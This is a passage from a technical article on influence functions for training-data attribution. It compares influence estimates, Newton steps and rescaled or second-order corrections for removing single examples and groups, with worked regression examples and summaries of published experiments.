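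Some earlier analyses assumed curvature only between the old parameters and the retrained ones, or only near the retrained ones. This assumption is more plausible, but checking it requires knowing roughly where the retrained parameters are, which is what the approximation is meant to estimate.

### Conditions near the Newton step

Rubinstein and Hopkins replace the global requirement with conditions around the end of the Newton step, a point that one can compute. Let c be the smallest curvature of the remaining loss in any direction within a ball of radius r around that point. Let b be the largest value of the change in the Hessian multiplied by the Newton step, measured along the step's path. If b/c is less than r, the remaining loss has a minimum within b/c of the end of the step. For a convex loss, that minimum is the retrained model.

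At the end of the Newton step, the gradient has length at most b, so the slope of the loss in any direction is at least −b. Along any straight line from that point, the slope rises by at least c per unit of distance, so the loss can only increase beyond a distance of b/c. The minimum must therefore lie within b/c of the end of the Newton step. This argument uses the Hessian's change only along the Newton step, whereas M in the older bound covers changes in every direction.

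The intercept model with ten examples is small enough to check by hand. With two positives, deleting one gives b = 0.25, and by the theorem the retrained θ is within 0.33 of the Newton step. The actual distance is 0.14, so the bound is loose by a factor of about 2.4. With one positive, deleting it gives b = 0.56, but r·c is at most about 0.12 for any radius r, so the condition always fails. This is correct, because no retrained model exists, but it can't be detected from the influence estimate and the Newton step alone.

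If the loss is not convex, the theorem still guarantees a local minimum near the Newton step, but retraining might not find it.

### Rates for logistic regression

To compare the two approximations quantitatively, Rubinstein and Hopkins study logistic regression with n independent examples whose d inputs are standard Gaussian variables. They delete k examples, assume that k and d are both far below √n, and use no penalty. The parameters that would be best for the whole population have a length that does not grow with n or d, but the labels need not follow a logistic model. The paper proves matching upper and lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors:

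| Distance between parameters | Average over random sets | Worst set of size k |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retrained model | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Influence estimate and Newton step | (k^1.5·d^0.5 + k^0.5·d^1.5)/n² | (k² + k^0.5·d^1.5)/n² |

A single gradient has length about √d, and the gradients of k randomly chosen examples partly cancel, so their sum has length about √(kd). The Hessian is of order n in every direction, so the removal effect is about √(kd)/n. The third derivatives are also of order n, so dividing them by the Hessian leaves a Newton error of about the squared effect, kd/n². The gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step is exactly H⁻¹·H_rem·(H − H_rem)⁻¹g. The removed examples' Hessian, H_rem, has size up to about k + d, so the gap is about (k + d)/n times the effect, or (k + d)√(kd)/n², as in the table.

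Relative errors are easier to interpret than these distances. Dividing the random-set rates by the effect size gives a consequence that the theorem does not itself state:

relative error of the influence estimate ≈ (k + d)/n

relative error of the Newton step ≈ √(kd)/n

The influence estimate's total error combines its gap from the Newton step with the Newton step's own error. Since √(kd) is never more than half of k + d, the total is at most on the order of (k + d)/n. For k = 1, the relative error is about d/n, which is the average leverage in linear regression. With a million examples, 100 inputs and 10 random deletions, the influence estimate is off by about 0.011% of the effect and the Newton step by about 0.003%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

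The Newton step is clearly more accurate on random sets when k and d are very different. For one deletion and 100 inputs, its error is about 10 times smaller. When k and d are similar, the two methods have the same rate and can differ only in their constants. For the worst sets, the Newton step has a clear advantage only when k is much smaller than d. Once k exceeds d, both distances in the worst-case column are of order k²/n².

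When k and d are far below √n, though, the relative error of the influence estimate on random sets is far below 1/√n, which is too small to matter for most purposes. The theorem therefore shows which method is better but does not by itself explain the large errors people see in practice, which arise when d is a substantial fraction of n. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the random-set rates still hold when k and d are constant fractions of n. If so, the relative error of the influence estimate would also be a constant fraction, and more data would reduce it only if the model stayed the same size. For the worst sets, they expect an extra Newton error of k²d^1.5/n³, because someone choosing the deletions could push the parameters towards a single remaining example with unusually large third derivatives.

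One of their experiments goes beyond the proven range, using 65,536 synthetic examples with 512 inputs, which is more than √n = 256. The Newton step was still much closer to retraining than the influence estimate was, especially for large random deletions, and the same was true for a film-review classifier. Real inputs are not Gaussian, so I would treat the formulas as a guide to how errors grow rather than a prediction of the error for a particular deletion.

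### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Much of the theory above comes from work on cross-validation. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains the model n times, each time without one example, and averages the losses on the omitted examples to estimate how well the model would do on new data. Approximating the retrained parameters with a Newton step or an influence estimate avoids nearly all of that computation, which matters most when one has to repeat the procedure for every candidate penalty.

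Wilson and colleagues prove that both replacements give a score within order 1/n² of exact cross-validation, for all penalty strengths at once. They assume enough curvature, a Hessian that changes at a limited rate, and gradients that are not too large on average. Under roughly the same conditions, the model chosen with the approximate score has parameters within order 1/n of those of the model chosen by exact cross-validation. This difference is small compared with how much the parameters vary from one training set to another, which is typically of order 1/√n.

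The errors of the two approximations differ in their dependence on d, which bounds in n alone don't show. For one deletion, Rubinstein and Hopkins give rates of d/n² for the Newton step's error and d^1.5/n² for its gap from the influence estimate, so the Newton step is more accurate by a factor of about √d in their setting.

The influence estimate can take much less computation than the Newton step. *Approximate Cross-Validation for Structured Models* (2020) points out that the influence estimate uses the same matrix inverse for every choice of held-out data, whereas the Newton step generally needs a new one each time. For a single example in logistic regression, the Newton step takes almost no extra computation, because dividing by 1 − h replaces the new inverse.

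Neither method applies directly to the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of each parameter, because that penalty has a corner at zero. Wilson and colleagues handle this by approximating only the smooth part of the loss with a quadratic and keeping the penalty exact. They show that earlier extensions to such penalties do not achieve the same guarantees.

For the intercept model with ten examples and two positives, the average training loss is 0.500 and exact leave-one-out cross-validation gives 0.641. Influence functions estimate the cross-validation score as 0.605, and the Newton step estimates it as 0.617. Both estimates close most of the gap between the training loss and the exact score. With a single positive, exact cross-validation gives an infinite loss, because a model trained only on negatives assigns the positive a probability of zero. The influence estimate is 0.43, which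 looks like an ordinary score.

Giordano and colleagues found the same bias on simulated data with 100 inputs, using logistic regression and Poisson regression, which predicts counts. Across 50 datasets, the influence method consistently estimated a lower error than exact cross-validation, but the difference was small compared with the improvement over the training error. It was also about ten times faster than exact cross-validation. Koh and colleagues explain the direction of the bias by proving that, up to third-order terms, the influence method never estimates a larger rise in loss on the removed examples than the Newton step does.

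Giordano and colleagues also tried a model with about 39,000 parameters that clusters mouse genes by their activity after an influenza infection. They used cross-validation over time points to choose how flexible the fitted curves should be. For the most flexible curves, the error rose on held-out data but not on training data, and the influence estimate showed this rise. The estimate differed from exact cross-validation by no more than exact cross-validation differed from the test error. Its accuracy depended on how the model had been trained. Some standard optimizers stopped where the gradient was still fairly large, and there the estimate did not work well. Switching to an optimizer that uses second derivatives considerably improved the match with exact cross-validation.

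## Removing many examples together

People often want influence estimates for groups of examples, such as all the records from one hospital or all the labels from one contractor. Even when each estimate is accurate for its own example, their sum may be only a small fraction of the effect of removing the whole group.

The influence estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates, unless the measurement itself depends on the group. The true effects of removal generally don't add up this way. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) trace the additivity of the estimates to the first-order approximation, which multiplies every member's gradient by the same H⁻¹ regardless of which other examples are removed. But each removal changes the curvature, and so changes the effect of removing the others.

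### Two points that hide each other

In the five-point regression, the fitted line had a slope of 0.273. Removing both points at (2, 0) leaves only the three at (1, 1), so the slope rises to exactly 1, a change of 0.727. The two influence estimates sum to 0.198. The exact effects of the two single deletions sum to 0.312, still less than half the true change.

| Points removed | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of exact single deletions | True change in slope |
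|---|---|---|---|
| both at x = 2 | 0.198 | 0.312 | 0.727 |
| two at x = 1 | −0.132 | −0.145 | −0.162 |
| one at x = 1, one at x = 2 | 0.033 | 0.083 | 0.061 |

Deleting the two points at x = 2 one after the other shows where the missing effect comes from. The first deletion raises the slope by 0.156 and the second by 0.571. After the first deletion, the remaining point's leverage rises from 0.36 to 0.57 because it now supplies a larger share of the curvature. Deleting either point alone has a small effect because the other still pulls the line down.

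In the last row, the changes from the single deletions add up to more than the change from removing both points. Removing the point at x = 1 lowers the slope, and removing the point at x = 2 raises it. Each removal also reduces the curvature, which amplifies the effect of the other. The point at x = 2 supplies four times as much curvature as the point at x = 1, so removing it amplifies the downward change more than removing the point at x = 1 amplifies the upward change.

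### Identical copies

For k identical copies of one example, the group effect has a simple formula. Let each copy have gradient g₁ and leverage h. The summed gradient is k·g₁, and the copies' part of the Hessian is k·c·xxᵀ, where c is the second derivative of the loss with respect to xᵀθ. The Sherman–Morrison formula then gives

Newton step = k·H⁻¹g₁ / (1 − k·h)

The numerator is the influence estimate for the group. In linear regression, the Newton step is the exact removal effect, so the influence estimate equals the exact effect multiplied by 1 − k·h. With k = 2 and h = 4/11, this factor is 3/11, and dividing the estimate of 0.198 by it gives the exact effect, 0.727. Koh and colleagues prove the same formula for the Newton step in binary classifiers such as logistic regression.

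Suppose a linear regression's training set contains 1,000 copies of an example, each with leverage h = 0.0009. The influence estimate for deleting one copy is within 0.1% of the true effect, because the other 999 still supply almost the same curvature. The estimate for deleting all 1,000 is only a tenth of the true effect, because together they supply 90% of the curvature in that example's direction. Correcting each copy for its own leverage would barely help, since it only divides by 1 − h, or 0.9991. Checking the leverages one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the error depends on the copies' combined share of the curvature.

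Examples that resemble each other can behave similarly to exact copies. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes groups of related training examples whose total effect on a prediction is much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

### When single deletions show almost nothing

Effects can also fail to add up for reasons other than missing curvature. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) treat a model's output as a function of which examples are in the training set, with each example included independently with probability p. They prove that the average effect of deleting a group equals p times the sum of its members' average individual effects, plus a remainder from interactions among members. The factor p appears because deleting an example changes nothing if the training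 set didn't contain it.

They illustrate the remainder with a model that classifies a test example correctly only if it has seen more than half of a set of related training examples. Suppose there are 20 related examples, each included in training with probability p = 0.9. Any one example changes the result only when exactly ten of the other 19 are present, which happens with a probability of about 0.00003. Deleting ten of the 20 changes a correct classification from almost certain to impossible. The group effect is more than 3,000 times the sum of the ten individual effects, even though the individual effects are computed exactly for deletion, not estimated from a derivative.

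Saunshi and colleagues also consider a smoother version in which the log-odds of a correct answer rise in proportion to the number of related examples. The effects of deletions then add up exactly in log-odds, but not in probability, which levels off near 1. They suggest that this is one reason group predictions in earlier work fitted so well on a log-odds scale. Measuring log-odds can't be a general remedy, because the copies formula applies to xᵀθ, which is already the log-odds in logistic regression.

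### Testing 1,700 groups per dataset

Nobody had tested systematically how well influence estimates predict the removal of a sizable fraction of real training data until Koh and colleagues did so in 2019. They trained logistic regressions with a ridge penalty, or the multiclass version (softmax regression), on five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 |
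| Enron | detect spam | 4,137 | 3,289 |
| Dogfish | distinguish dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| MNIST | recognize handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 |
| CDR | find statements that a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 |

The experiments used 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples (slightly fewer for MNIST, where each digit makes up only about a tenth of the data). The groups were meant to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, so most consisted of examples that should push the model the same way. In 100 groups, the examples had similar values of a single feature. Another 100 groups came from clusters of similar inputs, and 100 from clusters of similar gradients. One hundred were drawn at random from a single class, and 100 from the whole dataset. The remaining 1,200 came from examples with large positive or large negative estimated influence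 on the loss of one of six test examples.

They retrained the model without each group and compared the estimates with three measurements: the raw prediction xᵀθ on a test example (except for MNIST, which has ten classes), the loss on that example, and the self-loss, which is the total loss on the removed examples. The gradient of the self-loss is the summed gradient g, so the estimate is gᵀH⁻¹g. This estimate is still first-order, but it is not additive because it includes a product for every pair of removed examples.

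The rank correlations mentioned earlier were high, from 0.89 to 0.99, across all datasets and measurements, although most of the estimates were too small. The experimental design probably raised the correlations, because group sizes varied a hundredfold and over two thirds of the groups came from the extremes of estimated influence, so the predicted effects were widely spread. Groups of similar size and estimated effect are harder to rank.

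For test loss, the estimated changes were consistently too small only when removing the group raised the loss. A convex loss lies above its tangent, so the estimate is too small when the loss rises but can overstate a fall, as with the mean of four numbers. Koh and colleagues could reduce this error by evaluating the loss directly at the estimated parameters.

They also computed Newton steps for the four datasets other than MNIST. These were close to the retraining results, though less so for Diabetes. Most of the error in the influence estimates therefore came from ignoring the loss of the removed examples' curvature, rather than from changes in the curvature of the remaining examples. Stronger penalties made the estimates more accurate and raised the correlations.

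### How far the estimate can fall short

A ridge penalty limits the underestimation because its curvature stays when the examples leave. Let λ be the curvature that the penalty adds in every direction, and let σ be the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction without the penalty. No group can supply more than σ/(σ + λ) of the total curvature in any direction. For identical copies this means that k·h is at most σ/(σ + λ), and substituting this into the copies formula gives, for the size of the predicted change in xᵀθ,

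influence estimate ≤ Newton step ≤ (1 + σ/λ) × influence estimate

Koh and colleagues prove a similar result for the self-loss of any group, with the larger factor 1 + 3σ/(2λ) + σ²/(2λ²) and an additional error from the third derivatives of the measurement. The factor is larger because the self-loss is curved. If the Newton step is close to retraining, both results imply that the points on a plot of estimated against actual effects lie between two straight lines through the origin.

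The band guarantees the direction of the error but only loosely limits its size. If λ is 1% of σ, the Newton step can be up to 101 times the influence estimate for identical copies and up to about 5,150 times for self-loss. The experiments used penalties weak enough to allow very wide bands, yet the points followed a narrow curve, so the theory is consistent with the high correlations but does not explain them.

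### Wrong signs and wrong rankings

No such band exists for the prediction on a test example once the examples in the group differ from one another. Removing curvature can only lengthen the step in a model with one parameter, but with several parameters it can also change the step's direction, because a group may supply most of the curvature in one direction and very little in another.

Adding up influence estimates can give the wrong sign for a group's effect, even when the exact single-deletion effects add up. Suppose two examples in a linear regression move the parameters in unrelated directions (xₐᵀH⁻¹x_b = 0), so that their exact effects are additive. One has an influence estimate of +1 on a test prediction and leverage 0.9, and the other has an estimate of −2 and leverage 0.1. The estimate for the pair is −1, but the true effects are +10 and −2.2, so removing both raises the prediction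 by 7.8.

Koh and colleagues constructed a dataset on which such failures are common. They drew 120 points with 60 features from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class, and used a very weak penalty. From all possible pairs of points, they chose the 120 pairs for which the influence estimate and the Newton step moved the parameters in the most different directions. They then solved for a test input that made the two methods' predictions nearly uncorrelated. For some pairs, the predictions had opposite signs. They compared the influence estimate with the Newton step rather than with retraining, and chose the pairs and the test input to make the estimate fail, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not that they are typical.

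In their other counterexample, each removed group contains only copies of a single point, so the estimate always has the right sign and is never larger than the Newton step. The dataset has four distinct points, each repeated many times, with one point from each class on each of two perpendicular axes. Changing the points' distances from the origin changes how quickly 1/(1 − k·h) grows along each axis. With suitable distances, the groups from the two axes fall on two separate lines. The estimates can then rank groups incorrectly despite consistently underestimating their effects, because a group with a small estimate can have a much larger effect than one with a bigger estimate.

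### Labeling functions and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues studied two cases where the groups arose in practice rather than being chosen at random or designed to cause trouble. In the chemical and disease dataset, 28 short programs called labeling functions produced the training labels. Each program either labels a sentence or abstains, and its group is the set of examples it labeled. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing each group on test loss was 1.

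Programs that labeled more examples had more influence, but more precise programs did not. Part of the reason is that each program gives only positive or only negative labels. Removing a program that labels many examples shifts the balance between the classes, which improves the model on one class and makes it worse on the other. Adding the two effects together would hide much of this change.

The other case used MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the sentences agree, contradict each other or are neutral. Each of the 380 groups contained the examples written by one crowdworker. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across genres of text. The model, a logistic regression on averaged word vectors, had a test accuracy of only 50.4%, so the findings about individual workers may not carry over to better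 models.

The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. Koh and colleagues write that the most prolific worker, who wrote about 35,000 examples, had a negative influence on test performance. But they also write that retraining without those examples made performance worse, which would mean that the examples helped. If a worker's examples improved the model on fiction, they tended to make it worse on government documents, and vice versa.

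### Random and coherent groups of the same size

A random group that is large compared with the number of parameters contributes roughly its proportional share of the curvature in every direction. If it contains a fraction q of the data, removing it leaves a Hessian of about (1 − q)H, and the Newton step is about the influence estimate divided by 1 − q. When each group is a tenth of the data, the estimates are all about 10% too small, so the ranking of the groups doesn't change. A coherent group of the same size might contribute 90% of the curvature in one direction, and the estimate in that direction would be only a tenth of the Newton step. Removing a coherent group also moves the model further, because its gradients tend to point the same way instead of partly canceling.

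Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, compared random groups with groups from a single class, using logistic regression on handwritten digits. They measured how much a second-order term improved the estimates' correlation with retraining results, which indicates how much the first-order estimate missed. The improvement was slight for small random groups, at least 15% for single-class groups of every size, and almost always above 40% for random groups with more than 36% of the data. Dividing every estimate by the same 1 − q would leave the correlation unchanged, so the proportional-share argument misses something important for groups that large.

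Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a group's summed estimate can be near zero either because its members hardly matter or because their large contributions cancel. They removed random groups of 1% of the data in a logistic regression and two neural networks. The summed estimate tended to be less accurate when the individual estimates within a group varied more. High variance within a group could therefore warn of an inaccurate estimate, although it does not bound the error.

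Choi and colleagues also found that the summed estimates ranked random groups accurately even where the magnitudes were inaccurate. They compared the estimates with the solution to a substitute problem, not with retraining. The substitute problem reweights the group while penalizing departures from the original model's outputs and parameters. Heo and colleagues retrained from scratch, using groups of examples chosen to be similar. Across six combinations of dataset and model, including neural networks, the first-order estimate's rank correlation with the retraining results ranged from strong on handwritten digits to near zero on the harder combinations.

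### Adding examples instead of removing them

Adding k copies of an example increases the curvature instead of reducing it. The same derivation gives

change from adding = −k·H⁻¹g₁ / (1 + k·h)

This is again exact for linear regression. The influence estimate for adding points has the same size as for removing them and the opposite sign, but now it is too large. In the five-point regression, adding two more points at (2, 0) lowers the slope by 0.115, while the estimated drop is 0.198. Removing the two existing points raises the slope by 0.727, more than six times as much as adding two lowers it, but the estimated change is 0.198 in both cases.

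The overestimate grows with the size of the group, because each extra copy has less effect than the one before, but the estimated effect is the same for every copy. Adding 100 points at (2, 0) gives an estimated fall in the slope of 9.9, but the slope can't fall by more than 0.273, because a slope of zero already fits the new points perfectly.

The curvature of the loss adds a separate error to predictions of test loss. Heo and colleagues show that switching from removal to addition reverses the sign of the linear term in the predicted change of loss, but not the sign of the quadratic term. The table gives the direction of each error in the simplest case, where the group consists of identical copies and the loss is convex. "Helpful" examples are those that lower the test loss.

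| Change | Test loss | Error from training curvature | Error from the curved test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove helpful examples | rises | estimate too small | estimate too small |
| Remove harmful examples | falls | estimate too small | estimate too large |
| Add helpful examples | falls | estimate too large | estimate too large |
| Add harmful examples | rises | estimate too large | estimate too small |

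Choosing new training data means adding helpful examples, and in that case both errors exaggerate the benefit. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Taking the examples with the highest individual influence estimates gave an average score of 57.3 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random selection. The cause is easier to see in their tests on small image classifiers, where small selections made this way came mostly from a few classes.

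Koh and colleagues suggest that overestimation might be useful for judging how vulnerable a model is to data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples. An estimate that exaggerates the attacker's effect would be cautious. But for harmful additions, the two errors in the table have opposite directions, so the estimated rise in test loss could be too low.

### What later theory explains

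Koh and colleagues left open why the correlations on real data were so high, and how much they depended on the particular models, datasets and groups. They considered the accuracy of the Newton step a promising clue. Rubinstein and Hopkins later explained why the step is accurate for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, and gave error rates for both random and worst-case groups.

Their theorem does not explain the correlations. It bounds the length of the error in the parameters but not its direction, so it can't show that estimates will be too small or that groups will be in the right order. It also requires the number of features and the number of removed examples to be far below √n, and none of the five datasets meets this condition. Diabetes comes closest, but its 127 features are only slightly below its √n of 141, and its largest groups contain 5,000 examples.

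Experiments have partly answered whether the pattern extends to other models and groups. Heo and colleagues found near-zero correlations, so it does not hold for every model and every kind of coherent group. Basu and colleagues tested a neural network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and found no significant correlation for random or single-class groups, with or without their second-order term. No proof yet explains why, for logistic regression on real data, coherent groups with up to a quarter of the examples should be ranked in nearly the right order.

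## Corrections that add curvature or interactions

The Newton step accounts for the change in curvature when examples are removed, but it needs a new matrix inverse for every group and is not additive. With an additive method, one can score each training example once for a given test query, sort the scores, and find the group of any given size with the largest predicted effect. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes this routine and points out that it ignores interactions and over-counts near-duplicates. Several corrections are meant to improve on the influence estimate with less computation than a Newton step for every group, and some remain additive.

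### Rescaled influence

Rescaled influence adds up the Newton steps for single deletions. If Hᵢ is example i's part of the Hessian and gᵢ its gradient, the predicted parameter change for a group is

rescaled influence = Σ (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ

with the sum running over the removed examples. In a generalized linear model, such as linear or logistic regression, each term is simply the example's influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is its leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins believe that adding up single-deletion Newton steps to predict a group's effect is new. *Newfluence* (2025) proposes the same correction for single examples, with theory for generalized linear models whose loss has a guaranteed minimum curvature.

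Once H⁻¹ is available, computing each leverage takes one matrix–vector product, and the extra running time was negligible in Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments. If the model is too large to store H⁻¹, the correction adds more computation, because the leverages need one solve per training example, while a plain influence estimate needs only one per measurement. Outside generalized linear models, the correction is still fast if each example contributes curvature in only a few directions.

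Linear regression shows exactly what the method leaves out. Let X_rem be the matrix whose rows are the inputs of the k removed examples, and e their residuals. Let P be the k × k matrix with entries xᵢᵀH⁻¹xⱼ. The leverages are on its diagonal, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much the curvatures of two examples overlap. The exact removal effect is

parameter change = −H⁻¹X_remᵀ(I − P)⁻¹e

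Setting P to zero gives the influence estimate, and keeping only its diagonal gives rescaled influence. Rescaled influence is therefore exact when the removed examples' curvatures don't overlap, however high their individual leverages are.

### How much overlap is too much

Rubinstein and Hopkins bound the gap between rescaled influence and the Newton step for any convex loss. Let ρ be the largest overlap between the curvatures of two different examples, and ε the largest overlap between one example's curvature and another's gradient. Let A be 1/(1 − h) for the example with the highest leverage, B the largest length of a single gradient after multiplication by H^(−1/2), and η the largest response of the measurement to any one example's curvature. If k is at most 1/(2Aρ), then

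gap ≤ k²·η·(1 + 2A)·(ε + A·B·ρ)

The factor k² appears because k examples form about k² ordered pairs, and each pair can add an error. If ρ and ε are both zero, the bound is zero.

In high dimensions, unrelated inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the overlaps are small. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs and more examples than features, the typical leverage is d/n and the typical overlap is about √d/n. With 2,048 features, the off-diagonal entries of P are therefore about 45 times smaller than the diagonal ones. Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that the relative error for the k most influential examples is then about k√d/n. With 10,000 examples and 2,500 features, deleting ten examples would give an error of about 5%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The earlier guarantee for influence estimates, from *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, requires k to be below roughly n/d², which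 is far less than one deletion here.

Near-duplicates violate the condition. The overlap between two identical copies equals the leverage of each. In the earlier example of 1,000 copies with leverage 0.0009 each, the theorem therefore covers at most about 555 deletions.

### Tests on logistic regression

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the methods on five classification tasks: natural versus artificial sounds, cats versus dogs, cars versus trucks, dogs versus fish, and spam detection. For the sounds and images, they trained a logistic regression on 512 or 2,048 features from a pretrained network. The ratio of features to training examples ranged from 0.2 to slightly more than 1. They removed 0.1% to 5% of the data at a time, choosing random sets, clusters of similar examples, and sets with high estimated influence. They then checked how closely each method's estimates of predicted probabilities,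 test loss and self-loss matched the results of retraining.

Rescaled influence matched both retraining and the Newton step in nearly every test, while the influence estimate was usually too small. On the dog and fish data, rescaled influence remained accurate under weak penalties, where the influence estimate failed. Rescaled influence was less accurate on the sound data and on some of the smaller subsamples of film reviews.

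Influence estimates most clearly failed to rank groups correctly on the cats and dogs data. The relationship between estimated and actual effects depended on how the groups were chosen, so the estimates put the groups in the wrong order, but rescaled influence remained accurate. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that influence estimates rank groups well when most examples have similar leverage. This partly answers the question Koh and colleagues left open about their high correlations. It doesn't explain why the estimates also ranked coherent groups well when the groups contained up to a quarter of the data, where overlaps should matter much more than individual leverages.

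These tests evaluated each measurement directly at the predicted parameters. The predicted parameter changes add up across examples, but the resulting changes in loss do not, so an additive score for test loss also requires a linear approximation of the loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins report that using this approximation made little difference.

### A mislabeled image, and several copies of it

In another experiment on the cars and trucks, Rubinstein and Hopkins took a test image, reversed its label, added it to the training set and trained the model. They then predicted how removing the image would change the model's raw prediction xᵀθ for that same image. Influence estimates tended to be too small, while rescaled influence came much closer to the change found by retraining. Rescaled influence divides by 1 − h, which corrects for the image's effect on the model it helped to train.

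An attacker could defeat the correction by adding the image several times. Suppose a single copy would have leverage 0.5 in a linear regression. The influence estimate for removing that copy is half the true effect, and rescaling makes it exact. If the attacker adds nine copies, each has leverage of only 0.1, but together they supply 90% of the curvature in their direction. The influence estimate for removing all nine is 10% of the true effect, and rescaling raises it only to 11%. Each extra copy lowers the leverage of the others, so the correction shrinks as the error grows. Rubinstein and Hopkins say they do not expect the method to be a secure general defense against data poisoning.

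### A second rescaling for large random groups

Removing a large random group causes a different problem, because it removes a proportional share of the curvature even if no single example has much leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) therefore multiply rescaled influence by n/(n − k), where k is the number of removed examples, and call the result doubly rescaled influence. The factor is the same for all groups of the same size, so ranking them still only requires adding up scores.

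Under the same assumptions as their error rates for logistic regression, they prove that the doubly rescaled version is within about kd/n² of the Newton step on random groups. The singly rescaled version has an extra error of about k^1.5·d^0.5/n². Once k exceeds d, this matches the rate for the plain influence estimate, so the first rescaling no longer improves the rate. For the worst groups of a given size, both versions have the same upper bound, (kd + k²)/n². In their tests on synthetic data and film reviews, the doubly rescaled version and the Newton step were both much more accurate than the singly rescaled version, especially for large random removals.

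The factor n/(n − k) does not suit coherent groups. With a strong ridge penalty, it would also overcorrect, because deleting examples does not remove the penalty's curvature.

### Second-order group influence

Basu and colleagues continue the Taylor series for the parameters to second order instead of correcting each example separately. They also keep the total weight constant. If the group makes up a fraction q of the data and has lost a fraction t of its weight, every other example has weight 1 + tq/(1 − q). The zero-gradient condition becomes

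(1 + tq/(1 − q))·∇L(θ(t)) = t·g(θ(t))/(1 − q)

Now write the parameter change as t·a + t²·b. To the order needed, and ignoring third derivatives, ∇L is H(t·a + t²·b) and the group's gradient is g + t·H_rem·a. Matching the terms in t gives a = v/(1 − q), where v is the influence estimate H⁻¹g. Matching the terms in t² gives b = (H⁻¹H_rem·a − q·a)/(1 − q). At t = 1 the prediction is

parameter change ≈ v/(1 − q) + (H⁻¹H_rem·v − q·v)/(1 − q)²

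The last term measures how much the curvature removed with the group differs from the group's proportional share of the total. This term is zero when the group is perfectly representative, so v/(1 − q) equals the Newton step. When the group is coherent, the term includes overlaps between different examples that rescaled influence omits, so the estimate is not additive across examples.

The five-point regression is small enough to compare these predictions for the change in slope by hand.

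| Points removed | Influence estimate | Rescaled | Doubly rescaled | Second-order group | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both at x = 2 | 0.198 | 0.312 | 0.519 | 0.511 | 0.727 |
| two at x = 1 | −0.132 | −0.145 | −0.242 | −0.140 | −0.162 |
| one at x = 1, one at x = 2 | 0.033 | 0.083 | 0.139 | 0.060 | 0.061 |

The doubly rescaled version overshoots in the last two rows because five points are far too few for its assumptions. The second-order estimate does well when the group's share of the curvature is close to q, as in the last row, but falls well short when that share is much larger. If a group of copies makes up 1% of the data and supplies 90% of the curvature in its direction, the second-order estimate is about 1.9 times the influence estimate, while the true effect is ten times the influence estimate.

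Like the Newton step, the formula leaves out changes in the remaining examples' curvature, because Basu and colleagues assume that the third derivatives are small.

The main theorem describes increasing the group's weight. Deleting the group reverses the sign of the first-order term but not of the second-order term. Negating the whole estimate, which is correct for ordinary influence, would therefore subtract the second-order correction instead of adding it.

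On synthetic data with 10,000 examples and five features, the second-order estimates were fairly close to the results of retraining even when Basu and colleagues removed 60% of the data at random. The method needs one extra solve with the Hessian per group. On handwritten digits, the average running time rose from 16.7 to 28.2 seconds for groups of up to 20% of the data.

Since the estimate is not additive, finding the most influential group means solving an optimization problem over pairs of examples. Basu and colleagues solved an approximate version on 20,000 synthetic points and found groups with more estimated influence than the top-ranked individual examples. They scored both selections with the second-order estimate. The test therefore shows that the optimizer worked, but not that the groups would have a larger effect after retraining.

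### Why the second-order path can be unstable

A Taylor series in the example weights only makes sense if the model's parameters change smoothly with those weights. Heo and colleagues point out that this need not hold for non-convex models such as neural networks, because a minimum can disappear before an example's weight reaches zero.

For example, suppose that the weighted loss near the trained parameters is θ³/3 − (0.01 − t)θ, where t is the fraction of the weight removed. Its minimum is at θ = √(0.01 − t), which starts at 0.1 and disappears when t reaches 0.01. The slope of the path at t = 0 predicts a change of −5 over the full deletion, and the second-order term adds another −125. Neither term helps predict the result of full deletion, because the loss has no minimum once more than 1% of the weight is removed.

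Basu and colleagues' formula would avoid the −125 in this example because it omits third derivatives. But its correction applies H⁻¹ twice, which makes it sensitive to curvature errors in nearly flat directions. Underestimating the curvature there by half doubles the influence estimate and quadruples the part of the correction that contains H_rem. This matters for neural networks, where the Hessian is usually approximated. In Heo and colleagues' tests, adding the second-order term to the influence estimate gave unstable results, consistent with the poor results Basu and colleagues had reported for their own neural network.

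### Interaction-aware influence

Heo and colleagues keep the straight-line prediction of the parameters and correct the measurement instead. For a parameter change v, the second-order expansion of the measurement f is

f(θ + v) − f(θ) ≈ ∇fᵀv + ½·vᵀH_f·v

where H_f is the Hessian of f. The parameter change for a group is the sum of its members' individual changes, vᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ. Substituting this sum into the last term gives

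½·vᵀH_f·v = ½·Σᵢ Σⱼ κᵢⱼ, where κᵢⱼ = vᵢᵀH_f·vⱼ

The terms with i = j correct each example's own prediction, and the others are interactions between pairs. If f is a convex loss, κᵢⱼ is positive when examples i and j push the model in similar directions and negative when they push it in opposite directions.

In logistic regression, the interaction between examples a and b is

κ = (pₐ − yₐ)(p_b − y_b)·xₐᵀH⁻¹H_f·H⁻¹x_b

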